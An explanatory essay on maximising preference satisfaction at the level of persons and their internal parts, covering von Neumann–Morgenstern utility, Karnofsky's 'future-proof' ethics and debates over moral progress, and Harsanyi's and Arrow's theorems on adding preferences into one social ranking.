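# Maximising everyone's preferences, down to the parts of each person, as an ethical target

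## What would it mean to maximise the preferences of persons and of their parts?

Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should act to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, adding together the preferences of everyone affected and giving no one's extra weight because of who they are. Like other forms of utilitarianism, it judges actions by the total good they produce. Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the eighteenth century, measured that good by pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians measure it by whether people get what they want.

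Some versions of the idea count the preferences of a person's parts. People often want incompatible things at once, and their motives, values or brain systems can be described as if each had wants of its own. One could then try to satisfy those wants directly, without waiting for the person to settle on a single wish.

### Preferences, pleasure and welfare

An agent has a preference when it ranks one state of the world above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern value and not fact, subjective because they belong to somebody, and comparative because they compare one item with another, whereas a word like "good" assesses a single item. The states compared may be as small as tea or coffee with breakfast or as large as whole histories of the world, and they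 need not involve the person ranking them.

People mostly prefer what they expect to enjoy. The utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, puts the overlap between pleasure and preference at perhaps 90 per cent for his own selfish preferences. He also gives cases where the two differ, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling, a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences. Wanting and liking appear to depend on different brain systems, so a person may also crave something without enjoying it.

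The world satisfies a preference when it is as the holder prefers, whether or not the holder ever finds out. Suppose a woman gives up a baby for adoption and wants, more than almost anything else, the child to grow up healthy and loved. The child does, but the agency tells her nothing, and she dies forty years later fearing the opposite. The world satisfied her preference completely, but she got no pleasure from it. The word "satisfied" can mislead here because in ordinary speech a satisfied person is a contented one. The technical sense is closer to the way a number satisfies an equation.

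Whether the child's happiness was good *for the woman* is a question about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. There are two competing ways to picture the moral world when answering it. One contains agents, each of whom ranks possible worlds, and the other contains patients, for whom a world can be better or worse. Either can be written as a table of numbers, with a row for each person and a column for each world. An agent's row records what she wants, which is roughly an empirical matter, while a patient's row records what is good for her, which nobody can fill in without a judgement of value. The two rows are sure to match only for someone entirely selfish. A nurse who volunteers for an epidemic ward ranks the world in which she goes above the world in which she stays at home, and she may cheerfully agree that staying at home would be better for her.

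Philosophers and economists define welfare in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes views that tie it to material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, to mental states such as happiness, or to the fulfilment of wishes. Preferences determine welfare only on the last kind of view, and even there they match it poorly, because people have preferences about justice, tradition and the lives of strangers, which seem to have little to do with their own good.

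The choice of picture matters to anyone who wants to help. An altruist who works from the patient's row might buy the nurse a holiday when the nurse would much rather the money went to the ward. Working from the agent's row avoids this paternalism, but the altruist must then count wishes whose fulfilment brings no identifiable benefit to the people who hold them. Maximising preference satisfaction means working from the agent's row, so these wishes count too.

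### From rankings to numbers

Maximising a total requires quantities, which a ranking alone does not provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard way to get from a ranking to quantities. It starts with a finite set of options and an agent who ranks them completely and consistently. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, and the utility is called ordinal.

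Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, because they only give the order of an agent's preferences. A fair coin toss between options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the order and so represents the same preferences, but it raises the second average to 5 and makes the second toss look better.

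Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way round this by asking how people rank gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1:

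u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The calculation assumes that she values lotteries in this way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this assumption is justified if her preferences meet four conditions, each of which is disputed.

| Axiom | What it requires | A reason for doubt |
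|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other | It is unclear how to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | Speed may decide between one pair of cars, safety between another and beauty between a third |
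| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for $10, though they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, putting B in A's place within a lottery never makes the lottery worse | Many people take a sure $2,400 over a slightly risky chance of more, then reverse themselves when both options will probably pay nothing |

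The theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions exactly when there is some utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order she does. That function is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. One could set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, and Bangkok would then have to be 4. Any function *a*·u + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, represents the same preferences as u. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different-sized degrees, but if the temperature rose more from Tuesday to Wednesday than from Monday to Tuesday on one scale, it also did on the other.

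Adding preferences across people requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one holder's preference is stronger or weaker than another's. That judgement has to come from outside the axioms. If we multiply one traveller's utilities by ten, they describe her preferences exactly as well as before, but her preferences now count ten times as much in the total. Two travellers might even agree on every ranking and every gamble, and so be indistinguishable under the axioms, although one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

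### From Bentham's pleasure to preference views

For most of the nineteenth century, economists followed Bentham in thinking that people pursue pleasure, and they explained a preference for one thing over another by the greater pleasure it would bring. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised this on methodological grounds. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, reintroduced quantities but derived them from preferences. "Utility", which had meant a quantity of pleasure that explained people's preferences, came to mean a number that summarised them.

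In moral philosophy, the economist John Harsanyi asked in 1953 how someone would choose between social arrangements if she had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's position. He concluded that she would choose the one with the highest average utility. In 1955 he added a theorem that derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on rational choice.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare based his preference utilitarianism on the meaning of moral words. He held that saying one ought to do something means prescribing it for every case of the same kind, including those in which one is in somebody else's place. Suppose a man wants to practise the trumpet at midnight with a strength of 5, and two neighbours each want quiet with a strength of 3. If he fully imagines being each neighbour and having that neighbour's wants, he must weigh his 5 against their combined 6, and so he puts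 the trumpet away. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), a collection of essays on the theory, opens with one by Hare and one by Harsanyi.

Peter Singer, who had studied under Hare, brought preference utilitarianism to a much larger readership with *Practical Ethics* in 1979, which argued for giving equal consideration to the similar interests of humans and other animals. He was its best-known advocate, but has since moved to a view based on pleasure and suffering. Few philosophers now think that getting whatever one happens to want makes a life go well. Those who stay with preferences usually turn to idealised ones, meaning what a person would prefer if she were better informed, calmer and more careful in her reasoning.

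### One entry for each person, or one for each part

A woman who has just finished dinner might want a cigarette even though she has wanted to give up smoking for years. A component, or part, is something within a person that can be described as having wants of its own. Her craving and her resolution to quit might both count. Internal aggregation is the process by which a person's components yield one overall preference or choice. In her case, it is whatever determines whether she smokes after dinner.

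A person-level count adds up the overall preferences that result from that process, one for each person. A component-level count includes the craving and the resolution separately, along with every component of everyone else. Tomasik compares the brain to an electorate in which some groups of neurons push for one action and some for another, and asks whether the individual votes should count morally or only the result.

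In symbols, let *U*ᵢ(*x*) be the utility of outcome *x* for person *i*, and *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*) its utility for that person's component *j*. Suppose too that all the numbers are on a common scale, which is a large supposition. The two targets are then:

- person-level: choose the *x* with the greatest Σᵢ *U*ᵢ(*x*)
- component-level: choose the *x* with the greatest Σᵢ Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*)

Internal aggregation is the rule that combines person *i*'s various *u*ᵢⱼ into *U*ᵢ. If the rule were always simple addition, the two targets would be identical. Whether it is addition is partly a psychological question.

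The person-level count depends on what we take a preference to be. If the smoker lights up, an economist who infers preferences from choices will record that she preferred to smoke. Someone who takes preferences to be judgements may record the reverse, because the smoker might sincerely say, even as she smokes, that she would rather not be smoking. Tomasik suspects that many such conflicts involve a preference about a preference, as when drug addicts crave another dose and wish they had no craving. The smoker's resolution may be aimed more at her craving than at tonight's cigarette.

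Decision theorists also divide a person's preferences, but in a more modest way. Someone choosing a design for a building may rank the options differently by cost, looks and fire safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these rankings partial preferences, and the ranking she reaches with everything considered her total preference. Some theorists treat the total preference as a weighted sum of the partial ones. Others, including the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, think that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked influences the result. If they are right, there may be no fixed quantities to aggregate within a person. A partial preference is also still an aspect of one person's thinking. Counting preferences at the level of components involves a bolder claim, that the concern for cost, or a craving, itself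 holds preferences whose satisfaction matters in its own right.

### Coherent and future-proof

A coherent target must rank outcomes. The ranking need not be complete, because a person who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose without ordering the other four. But it must identify a best option, or several tied for best, and a circular ranking does not.

The target must also be free of contradiction, which is harder to ensure when people have preferences about their preferences. For example, if someone's only wish is that her wishes go unsatisfied, that wish is satisfied if and only if it is unsatisfied.

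Finally, the verdict must not depend on arbitrary description. A second encyclopedia article entitled *Decision Theory* calls the corresponding rule for individuals frame invariance, meaning that the evaluation of an act should not depend on how someone describes its consequences. People often break this rule. Receiving $300 and then $100 more leaves a person exactly as rich as receiving $500 and handing back $100, though the second feels like a loss. A sum of preferences could break the rule if the result depended on the choice of units, and a component-level count could also break it if the result depended on how people were divided into parts. For example, describing the smoker's resolution as two components (a fear of cancer and a wish to save money) should not double its weight.

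"Future-proof" is a different kind of standard. In *Future-proof ethics*, the essayist and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky (2022) used the term for an approach to ethics whose decisions will look better, after a great deal of moral progress, than those conventional wisdom recommends. He means both personal and social progress, so a person should be able to approve of her decisions after more thought and learning, and later generations should not find them abhorrent. On this basis he defends a minimal utilitarianism without assuming that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, so one way to complete it is with a preference-based account of what does.

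The reference to progress is essential, because a forecast of majority opinion in two hundred years would be a much weaker test. People might come to approve of a target because propaganda had persuaded them or because those in power had altered their desires, and their approval would then be poor evidence for it. A future-proof target has to keep appealing to people who have learned more, reasoned better and shed some of the prejudices of their time. It can be open to revision, but what they learn later should not make following it look like a serious moral mistake.

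## Why think that such a target would stand up to later moral judgement?

Karnofsky starts his case for a future-proof ethics from the many things people once did with a clear conscience that now look monstrous. He takes his examples from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Fathers almost everywhere once thought it their duty to beat their wives and children. Homosexuality was a hanging offence. Well into the twentieth century, American mobs tortured and burned people at picnics. The people who did these things mostly relied on a sense of right and wrong picked up from those around them, rather than on a mistaken theory. Most people still decide this way, which gives them little chance of noticing when their whole community is wrong.

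### Karnofsky's three pillars

Karnofsky thinks some moral intuitions are sound and others distorted. People find it convenient to believe that their own nation, race or sex is superior. They absorb the conventions of their community, and they mistake revulsion at unfamiliar people for moral disapproval. They also judge complicated questions almost at random, for instance by picturing one person an economic policy would hurt. Nobody can check every intuition for these distortions, but it may be possible to check a few very carefully. Karnofsky's first pillar, systemization, is to choose a small number of principles that seem unlikely to owe their appeal to the prejudices of the time, and to derive everything else from them.

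He compares this with science and law. Most people can guess how a vase will fall off a desk, but someone who knows the law of gravitation can also predict what will happen in unfamiliar situations. Judges who must apply written rules have less room for their moods and personal interests. The comparison with science is imperfect, because physicists can test a surprising prediction by experiment, while a moral thinker who reaches a surprising conclusion has to decide whether it exposes an old prejudice or a bad principle. Being systematic also doesn't favour any particular principles, so a great deal depends on which ones one picks. Catholic moral teaching is highly systematic, and Catholics who follow it consistently also accept conclusions that go against their feelings.

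Karnofsky picks thin utilitarianism and sentientism, which he thinks have survived much debate and rest on very general ideas about what it means to act ethically. Thin utilitarianism starts from the idea that ethics should concern the needs and wants of others rather than one's own projects. Relying on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, Karnofsky argues that anyone who takes this seriously must give benefits and harms consistent weights. If saving one child from drowning is worth as much as educating 100 others, then educating 101 is worth more than the rescue. Sparing someone a speck of dust in the eye is a much smaller benefit, but sparing enough people a speck would still outweigh saving the child's life.

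Sentientism is the view that anything able to feel pleasure and suffering counts morally. Karnofsky sees many of the worst moral errors as failures to count somebody, and he quotes an example from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*. A Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC praises a soldier, Pythion of Megara, for killing seven men, and then describes him as bringing sorrow to no one. The seven men came from another city and evidently did not count. Sentientism would count them, along with farm animals and, Karnofsky adds, any digital minds that could feel.

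These pillars are compatible with a preference-based account of benefit, since Karnofsky notes that one can use the capacity for pleasure and suffering to decide only *who* matters. But sentientism excludes any agent that has preferences without feelings, so someone who wanted to count every agent would have to give up sentientism, and with it part of Karnofsky's argument.

Some of the resulting conclusions are familiar, such as moving wealth from the rich to the poor, who benefit more from it. One of the stranger ones is that reducing the suffering of the billions of animals people treat terribly on factory farms could be more important than many causes that feel more urgent. Karnofsky admits such conclusions make him uncomfortable, but he suspects much of the discomfort is a reluctance to seem odd or to care about creatures unlike himself.

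He endorses the system only with substantial reservations, and he tries to compromise between it and common-sense ethics. He keeps rules against deceiving people and breaking his word, and he applies utilitarian reasoning only where it doesn't threaten those rules, such as when deciding where to donate. He prefers the system to rival theories largely because they give little guidance to someone choosing among thousands of worthy charities. That is a good reason to want a theory that covers many kinds of choices, but it is not evidence that later generations will approve of this one. Maximising everyone's preferences without such limits would be a bolder proposal than the one he defends.

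### Help on the other person's terms

The main argument for defining benefit by preferences is that other definitions let helpers impose their will on the people they help. Suppose a benefactor can either send a man a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5 per cent the chance that humanity will create a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the second. If the benefactor sends the ticket anyway, for the man's sake, the man will be furious, and it seems strange for an act of altruism to anger the person it is meant to help.

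The same thing can happen between two people. A helper can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine units and Bob none. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally. A helper who measures good by total pleasure chooses the equal split, because it produces ten units rather than nine. But Sally and Bob both wanted the other option, and we can suppose they would still want it after careful thought, so only the helper prefers what happened.

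A helper who believes in objective facts about welfare can reply that she is giving Sally and Bob what is truly good for them. She may still be wrong to overrule them, but that is the familiar dispute about paternalism. A helper who thinks that values come from people's own attitudes can't give this reply. When she gives people pleasure that they would gladly trade for something else, she is acting on her own idea of a good life, and she has no objective standard to justify preferring it to theirs.

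Tomasik finds the preference view plausible for a related reason. He ultimately wants his own preferences fulfilled, even when this makes him no happier, so he thinks the nicest way to treat others is to fulfil theirs. He calls preference utilitarianism "basically the Golden Rule". This view also gives more protection to someone who refuses to enter a machine that produces blissful experiences, since a helper concerned only with pleasure would have a reason to push her in. Unlike libertarianism, though, it can require a person to act against her wishes when other people, or her own future self, have stronger opposing wishes.

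The argument supports only a limited complaint against most accounts of welfare, because they recommend things that people generally like. A grandmother who gives a boy a guide to wildflowers when he asked for a games console has not harmed him, and he would rather have the book than nothing. The complaint is only that she followed her own ranking of his wishes instead of his. The argument is also most convincing when there is just one recipient. If two people want incompatible things, any choice overrules one of them, and the loser can hope at most that the helper weighed both wishes fairly. Many people would also object to satisfying some wishes, such as cruel ones, whoever holds them.

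Tomasik offers a different reply for those who value happiness. If a brain is like an electorate, the losing side's preferences should still count somewhat, even though the winning side controls behaviour. The Golden Rule then becomes an argument for counting the preferences of a person's parts. But a helper who sides with the losers may have to overrule the person herself, which the original argument was meant to rule out.

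### Chris and Dorothy

When people disagree, the helper needs a way to weigh their wishes against each other. Tomasik uses three imaginary universes to argue for adding the wishes up. The first contains only stars and empty planets, and nothing there seems to matter, because there is nobody for it to matter to. The second contains one organism, Chris, who cares only about his ethical duty to build domino towers. Because that universe contains no other ethical principle, Tomasik thinks building towers is the ethical thing to do in a "quasi-universal" sense.

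The third universe contains Chris and Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent people from building domino towers. If she holds her belief twice as strongly as he holds his, Tomasik suggests that her belief in some sense exists twice as much and deserves twice the consideration. If Chris's belief has a strength of 1 and Dorothy's has a strength of 2, building a tower scores 1 − 2 = −1, so there should be no towers. If two more organisms arrive who each share Chris's belief as strongly as he holds it, the score becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and the towers should be built. Applying this method to any finite number of organisms with finitely strong beliefs yields preference utilitarianism.

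This target is attractive because nobody has to decide whether domino towers are good. Neither Chris nor Dorothy can complain that the other's values received special treatment. An organism also doesn't need to be able to state its wishes for them to count. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain, and holds that the pain matters to the mouse even if the mouse cannot think "I wish this pain would stop".

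One can agree that nothing matters in an empty universe and still deny that Chris makes towers worth building by wanting them. Perhaps things start to matter when organisms appear because someone can then suffer or enjoy life. The mouse's pain is bad on either explanation, so that example doesn't help us choose between them. The idea that a stronger belief "exists more" is a metaphor. We could just as well say that Chris and Dorothy each have one belief, and that fairness requires giving each an equal say or tossing a coin. Tomasik's universes illustrate what impartial concern for preferences would look like, and they will persuade people who already think that wanting something gives others a reason to bring it about.

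### Progress or drift?

These arguments may be attractive now, but the future-proof standard requires them to remain attractive after moral progress. Some critics find that requirement circular, because we judge the past by present standards, find it worse, and then use its errors to justify a method that gives us standards much like our own.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky says that by moral progress he means changes that improve our ethics, not just any changes that occur. He calls himself a moral quasi-realist. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices if he had reflected and learned more. Similarly, someone can regard taste in art as subjective and still want to refine her own. He gives examples of progress, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and expects most readers to recognise them as such,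 but he doesn't prove that any past change was an improvement. If a reader calls these changes random, he accepts that he and that reader deeply disagree.

So the standard depends on some moral judgements we already make. It need not be viciously circular, though, because we can describe part of what improves a person's judgement without moral terms. For example, we can tell that someone has learned more about animals' nervous systems, or has removed a contradiction from her beliefs, before we agree on how people should treat animals.

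The appearance of moral progress in history is poor evidence on its own. In an online discussion of Karnofsky's piece, *moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a commenter illustrated this with Nico Mace's graph of random walks in many dimensions. It plots how far each point on a walk lay from the walk's position at step 10,000. If every step has length 1 and a random direction, the typical distance between step *t* and the end is √(10,000 − *t*). This distance is 100 at the start, 50 at step 7,500 and 10 at step 9,900. Someone looking back from the end would therefore see a long approach to her own position, even though nothing guided the walk.

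The same reasoning explains why people in the past would probably see decline. A visitor from five centuries ago might admire our technology and be appalled by our morals. We have reason to call the change progress only if later views differ from earlier ones in some way besides being closer to our own, and growing knowledge is the obvious candidate. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, an essay published in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore in July 2026, argues that discovering facts could eliminate almost all moral disagreements. Further reflection might remove others. For example, people would rather give money to one identifiable person than to a larger anonymous group. But they would surely prefer to help that same person and several more for the same money, if they didn't learn who any of them were. That suggests their original preference was a mistake by their own standards.

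The essay also lists moral claims that no discovery seems able to settle, including that everyone's experiences matter equally and that only experiences can be good or bad. The writer believes both, but the second conflicts with maximising preferences, because it implies that a mother gains nothing when her wish for her child comes true without her knowledge. A reader replied that falsely believing the world is as you want is worse than having it really be that way, even if both feel equally pleasant. If the writer is right that facts can't resolve this dispute, people could learn a great deal more and still disagree about whether to maximise preferences or pleasure.

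Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) is more optimistic about history in general. Sauer uses cultural evolution to explain modern moral improvements, considers the case for moral decline weak, and denies that progress requires objective moral truths. The commenter who posted the graph of random walks agrees that moral change isn't random, but doubts that the process behind it is reliably good. Moral ideas may spread because they sound good, solve practical problems, make people happier or help the people who hold them have children. In a wealthy society, sounding good might come to matter more than the other factors. Favouring ideas that sound good could produce welcome changes at first, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, and harmful ones later.

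Karnofsky replied that he had never proposed deferring to his future self. He asks what a future self would think after doing the kinds of things he expects to lead to progress. The commenter accepted that they might agree, and said that some processes produce conclusions that deserve trust, but was unsure which. Nobody in the exchange identified them. The future-proof standard therefore excludes brainwashing, but is not yet clear enough to settle a dispute between two thoughtful people who have reflected in different ways.

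### A circle that also narrows

Karnofsky relies on a historical pattern in which people gradually extended moral concern to foreigners, slaves, women and animals. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that people notice the groups added to the circle of moral concern but define away those removed from it. Ancient Greeks and Romans consulted gods about affairs of state and respected the gods' property and sacred places. Families made offerings to dead ancestors and kept their graves. Modern people let developers build on sacred land and let courts set aside the wishes of the dead, and they once ground up Egyptian mummies for paint. Gwern also points to cycles, such as judicial torture, which has come and gone in Europe and China, and the status of infanticide and abortion, which has shifted repeatedly.

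One reply is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them, so their concern did not narrow in principle. But the same reasoning weakens some favourite examples of moral progress. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's point that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in witchcraft have not become kinder, just as a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps when he believes there are no mice in the house. Changes in circumstance can also be mistaken for moral progress. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but Gwern suspects that this reflects its security from invasion more than any growth in mercy. If so, a serious threat could bring such executions back.

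Ancestors are a harder case than gods, because they did exist. Someone who values only experiences can say that nothing now makes the dead better or worse off. That answer is harder to give for someone who thinks a preference can be satisfied without its holder knowing. If a woman's wish for her child counts even when she never learns the outcome, it is not obvious why her wishes for her estate should stop counting when she dies. On this view, excluding the dead may be one of the moral errors that a future-proof ethics should avoid.

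### The utilitarians' record

Karnofsky's second piece of historical evidence is that utilitarians have often been ahead of their time. Bentham called for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and he was an early advocate of protecting animals. But we may remember Bentham partly because his causes won. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, was also a utilitarian. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), he attacked John Stuart Mill's arguments in *On Liberty* and Mill's defence of women's rights. Other utilitarians whom few people now read may have held similar opinions.

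A fair test would include the forgotten utilitarians and compare them with contemporaries of similar education who held other views. Karnofsky doesn't claim to have done this. He agrees that utilitarians could have been ahead of their time for other reasons, and calls the record suggestive. It may show that utilitarianism tends to attract people with good moral judgement, which he would take as a reason to listen to such people today. The record is weaker evidence about preferences in particular, because Bentham's utilitarianism was about pleasure.

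### Predicting later values and adapting to them

One way to prepare for a change in values is to predict the new values and act on them now. For example, a person might give up meat because she expects later generations to condemn factory farming. Gwern asks why, if we know what moral progress will consist of, we haven't made it already. Someone who knew that a coin would land tails would not keep guessing heads. Gwern suggests that societies may be slow to correct their ethics, so an unusually attentive person, or a young one without settled commitments, can adopt the new values before most people do.

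The other way is to adopt a target that refers to people's values without listing them. If later generations care more about wilderness and less about monuments, a planner who aims to satisfy preferences will protect more wilderness without having foreseen the change, while one who follows a fixed list of today's values will build too many monuments. Similarly, if Chris and Dorothy came to love domino towers, Tomasik's rule would favour building them.

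But a target can adapt to people's values without being future-proof. If 1,000 people in a town each want to drive out an unpopular man with a strength of 1, and he wants to stay with a strength of 500, adding up the preferences favours expelling him. That result follows the town's present values perfectly, but later generations might find it abhorrent. The rule for adding preferences also stays fixed while the preferences change. Calling this target future-proof therefore means predicting that people who have learned more and reasoned better would approve of deciding such cases by an impartial sum.

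## Can the preferences of many people be added into one ranking?

The sum that favoured expelling the unpopular man relied on the assumptions that adding is the right way to combine people's wishes and that the strengths of those wishes were all on one scale. The best-known argument for adding is Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, but it does not provide the common scale.

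### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about a group of people, a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over those outcomes. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy those axioms too. "Society's preferences" can simply mean the ranking of an impartial person who judges on everyone's behalf.
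- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Take any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ whose expected values represent the people's preferences, and any such function W for society. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome *x*:

W(*x*) = a₁u₁(*x*) + … + aₙuₙ(*x*) + b

The constant b doesn't affect the ranking, but the weights do. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) sets out what the conditions imply about them. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. For example, if W = u(Ana) − u(Ben), Ben's utility counts against a lottery, but society is still indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are. Strong Pareto rules this out by also requiring society to prefer one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. We can then choose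 weights that are all positive. The weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. If twins have identical preferences, for example, we can move some weight from one to the other without changing W.

Surprisingly, the conditions imply a sum even though none of them mentions adding. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why with an example about fruit. Suppose Ana and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least, and each cares only about their own fruit. Let society's utility be 1 if both get bananas, 0 if both get coconuts, *w* if Ana gets a banana and Ben a coconut, and *v* if they get the reverse.

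Ana's utility for an apple is 0.8, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut. If Ben gets a coconut either way, he doesn't mind whether Ana gets the apple or the gamble, so society must be indifferent too. Society's utility for an apple for Ana and a coconut for Ben is therefore 0.8*w*. If Ben's utility for a strawberry is 0.5, then by the same reasoning society's utility for a coconut for Ana and a strawberry for Ben is 0.5*v*.

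Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Both tosses give Ana an even chance of an apple and Ben an even chance of a strawberry, so each of them is indifferent, and society must be as well. If *x* is society's utility for the apple and the strawberry together, then:

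½*x* + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.8*w* + ½ × 0.5*v*

Doubling both sides gives *x* = 0.8*w* + 0.5*v*, a weighted sum of Ana's utility and Ben's. Expected utility theory already adds up the possible results of a lottery, and the coin tosses extend this to results that different people receive at the same time.

Harsanyi assumed in his proof, without saying so, that any outcome for one person could occur alongside any outcome for another. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* gives a geometric proof that doesn't need his unstated assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that slightly violates the Pareto condition is still close to a weighted sum.

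### The missing weights

If Ana and Ben both get bananas, the formula gives *w* + *v* = 1. The conditions don't determine how to divide that 1 between *w* and *v*. A society with *w* = 0.99 and *v* = 0.01 satisfies every condition, though hardly anyone would call it impartial. Karnofsky's claim that enough specks of dust outweigh a child's life also depends on the weights. If each additional person had half the weight of the one before, an unlimited number of specks would count for no more than twice as much as the first.

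It might seem natural to leave out the weights and simply add the utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between two options, X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | 1 | 1.2 |

The first sum favours X and the second favours Y, but Ben's preferences are the same in both. This is consistent with the theorem, because if society already has a ranking, doubling Ben's utilities halves his weight and leaves the ranking unchanged. The difficulty arises for someone who has no social ranking yet and hopes to get one by adding utilities.

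Only the sizes of the units can affect the ranking, because adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers would raise both totals equally and leave the same option ahead. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi distinguishes comparing utility levels from comparing utility differences. Someone wondering which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert is comparing differences, and a utilitarian needs only this kind of comparison. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how well its worst-off members do. Applying that principle to utilities requires comparing levels to find out who is worst off.

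Harsanyi thought anyone who accepts his conditions must act as if she could compare people's utilities, just as a rational gambler must act as if she had assigned probabilities. But this doesn't tell her which comparisons to make. John Broome held that Harsanyi's theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk deny both, because the theorem only adds up society's own valuations of what each person gets.

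### What happens without comparable strengths

One could avoid the problem by using only the order in which people rank the options. Suppose a town can afford only one of a park, a library and a pool. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben ranks the library first, then the pool, then the park. Cleo ranks the pool first, then the park, then the library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park, so majority voting picks no winner.

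The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while also meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, make no one a dictator, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. Economists call the last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

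If we could compare the strengths of different people's preferences, we could break the circle. Suppose that on a common scale Ana gives the park 1, the library 0.9 and the pool 0. Ben gives the library 1, the pool 0.2 and the park 0, and Cleo gives the pool 1, the park 0.3 and the library 0. The library wins with 1.9, ahead of the park with 1.3 and the pool with 1.2. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Arrow's because Harsanyi starts from one fixed set of preferences and an existing social ranking, whereas Arrow wanted a rule for constructing a ranking from any preferences people might have.

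Asking people about gambles is not enough to escape Arrow's result. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove a similar impossibility for people who all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The reason is easiest to see with only two options, X and Y. Ben's preferences over lotteries between them show only that he wants the highest possible chance of Y. His 0.6 has no meaning until we compare Y with something else, such as an option he would like even more.

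Peitler and Schlag argue that we should therefore consider other options, using an example from David Pearce. Four of five children in a kindergarten prefer option *x*, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option *y*, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. If we look only at how the children rank *x* and *y*, *x* wins by four to one. Option *x* stops looking attractive when we learn how each of the four would compare losing a toy with dying.

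### Ways of setting the scale

The simplest proposal is to score each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, then add the scores across people. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from slightly weakened forms of Arrow's requirements, strong Pareto, and the condition that people's identities don't matter. One version takes each person's best and worst from the options currently available, and the other from all options possible in the setting.

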